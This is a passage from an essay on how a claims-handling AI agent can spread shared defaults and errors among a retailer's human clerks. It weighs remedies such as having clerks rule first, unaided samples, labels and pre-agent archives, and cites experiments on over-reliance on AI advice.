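| Light | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Heavy | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Heavy users do best as individuals, so other people copy them, but a group of heavy users improves most slowly. In the simulations, heavy use took over whenever people could learn from anyone. Light use could take over if people learned mostly within their own group, because groups of light users then had time to pull ahead and others began to copy them. Over repeated runs, this happened only when people did more than about 90 per cent of their learning within the group.

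A retailer could imitate this by letting each office learn mainly from its own clerks and spreading the practices of whichever office did best. But Zhong and colleagues say their model lacks strong empirical validation. It also relies on a skill that everyone can see. If nobody can tell which office handles ambiguous claims best, separating the offices will preserve bad habits as reliably as good ones.

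### Breaking the links

An employer could try to interrupt the chain at several points. Each remedy has a cost, and none deals with all four harms.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Separate settings for each office | Customers with the same claim get different answers | Reviewers who have absorbed the agent's view |
| Clerks record their own ruling first | Extra time on every claim they review | Shared errors in claims the agent closes alone |
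| The agent sends ambiguous claims to people | Much of the labour the agent was meant to save | Reviewers who have absorbed the agent's view |
| Clerks write down their reasons | Time, and a risk of stock phrases | Rules that nobody authorised |
| Regular samples of unaided rulings | Slower answers for some customers | All four harms, since it only detects change |
| Labels on records that an agent influenced | New software and steady record-keeping | Lost local knowledge |
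| An archive from before the agent | Old prejudices and outdated facts stay in use | Shared errors |

Separate settings change the default directly. Personalised models can preserve variety in theory, but the workplace trial of Team Agent showed that an agent with local memory and instructions can still fail to understand local customs. Separate settings are also hard to justify to customers unless the differences reflect something real, such as an unreliable courier.

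The evidence is better for having clerks rule before they see the agent's answer. Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged whether defendants were guilty, with support from a supposed AI. Wrong support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement. The 150 participants in the first experiment were members of the public who judged three cases each, and the AI was wrong only about the last. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three measures meant to make people think before accepting an AI's recommendation reduced bias.

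Ruling first may also do little to prevent internalisation. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants drifted towards the network's bias even though they always answered first. Ruling first would at least leave a dated record of each clerk's own view, which the retailer could check for such a drift. A simpler measure is to add a pause. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that making people wait ten seconds before their final decision, when their trust in the AI was high, reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Ten seconds on each of 100 claims adds about 17 minutes. But because a pause works by helping people notice errors, it may help less with ambiguous claims, where there may be no error to notice.

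Sending ambiguous claims to people stops the agent from setting new precedents, provided it can tell which claims are ambiguous. It may also change how clerks treat the agent's other rulings. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions, each with two equally good options. One group received AI advice every time, while the other received none on two of the first six decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two. On those, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable switched to the AI's choice 53.3 per cent of the time if it had sometimes withheld advice, compared with 38.2 per cent if it hadn't. Among the other participants, the rate was 68.1 per cent if it had withheld advice and 73.4 per cent if it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

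The AI often recommended the second good option to someone who had already chosen the first, so many of those who switched replaced a sound judgement with an equally sound one. A clerk who copies a ruling on an ambiguous claim does much the same. However, participants were told that the AI gave advice only when it would help, while in fact the advice was withheld at random, so an agent that visibly kept to easy claims might have a different effect. Still, the result suggests that experienced clerks, who probably resist the agent best, could become more willing to follow it.

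Written reasons would help newcomers see why an office rules as it does and notice when a reason no longer applies. The clerk should write them rather than the agent, because *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that an agent's explanations can increase acceptance of wrong recommendations. In one set of five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. A clerk could easily check "the parcel was late", but not "refusal would be unkind". Clerks should also have to give a reason whether they accept or overrule the agent, because if only overruling required one, agreeing would be quicker.

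For unaided samples, the main question is how many claims to set aside. If clerks rule on 200 without the agent, the margin of error on their approval rate is about 7 percentage points either way. A sample that size can detect a rise from 40 per cent to 70, but not from 40 to 45. The retailer could go further and keep a few clerks away from the agent altogether, as a comparison group and as the slow learners in March's model. The retailer would have to judge these clerks by something other than speed, or they would have good reason to ask for the agent back.

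Labels would let a developer filter out claims on which an agent had advised, but they would not remove a default that clerks have internalised. The labels' effect on staff is hard to predict. A recruit who sees that the agent closed most of the files can discount them when she works out what her colleagues do. But in the experiment with faces, people moved towards the network's answers more when they knew the answers came from an AI. The retailer could avoid this risk by storing the labels in the database without showing them to clerks, but recruits would then not know which files the agent had closed.

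An archive from before the agent works like a pinned default in the formal model, except that it pulls towards the old average of 50 per cent. Suppose the offices' anchors move and each new model weights the archive at 0.2 and current practice at 0.8. Everything then settles at 50 per cent instead of 90. If the developer also pins its own default of 90 per cent with a weight of 0.2, leaving 0.6 for current practice, everything settles at 70. In both cases, the three offices become identical. To keep them different, the retailer would need a separate archive and a separate agent for each office, and customers' treatment would again depend on which office opened their letters.
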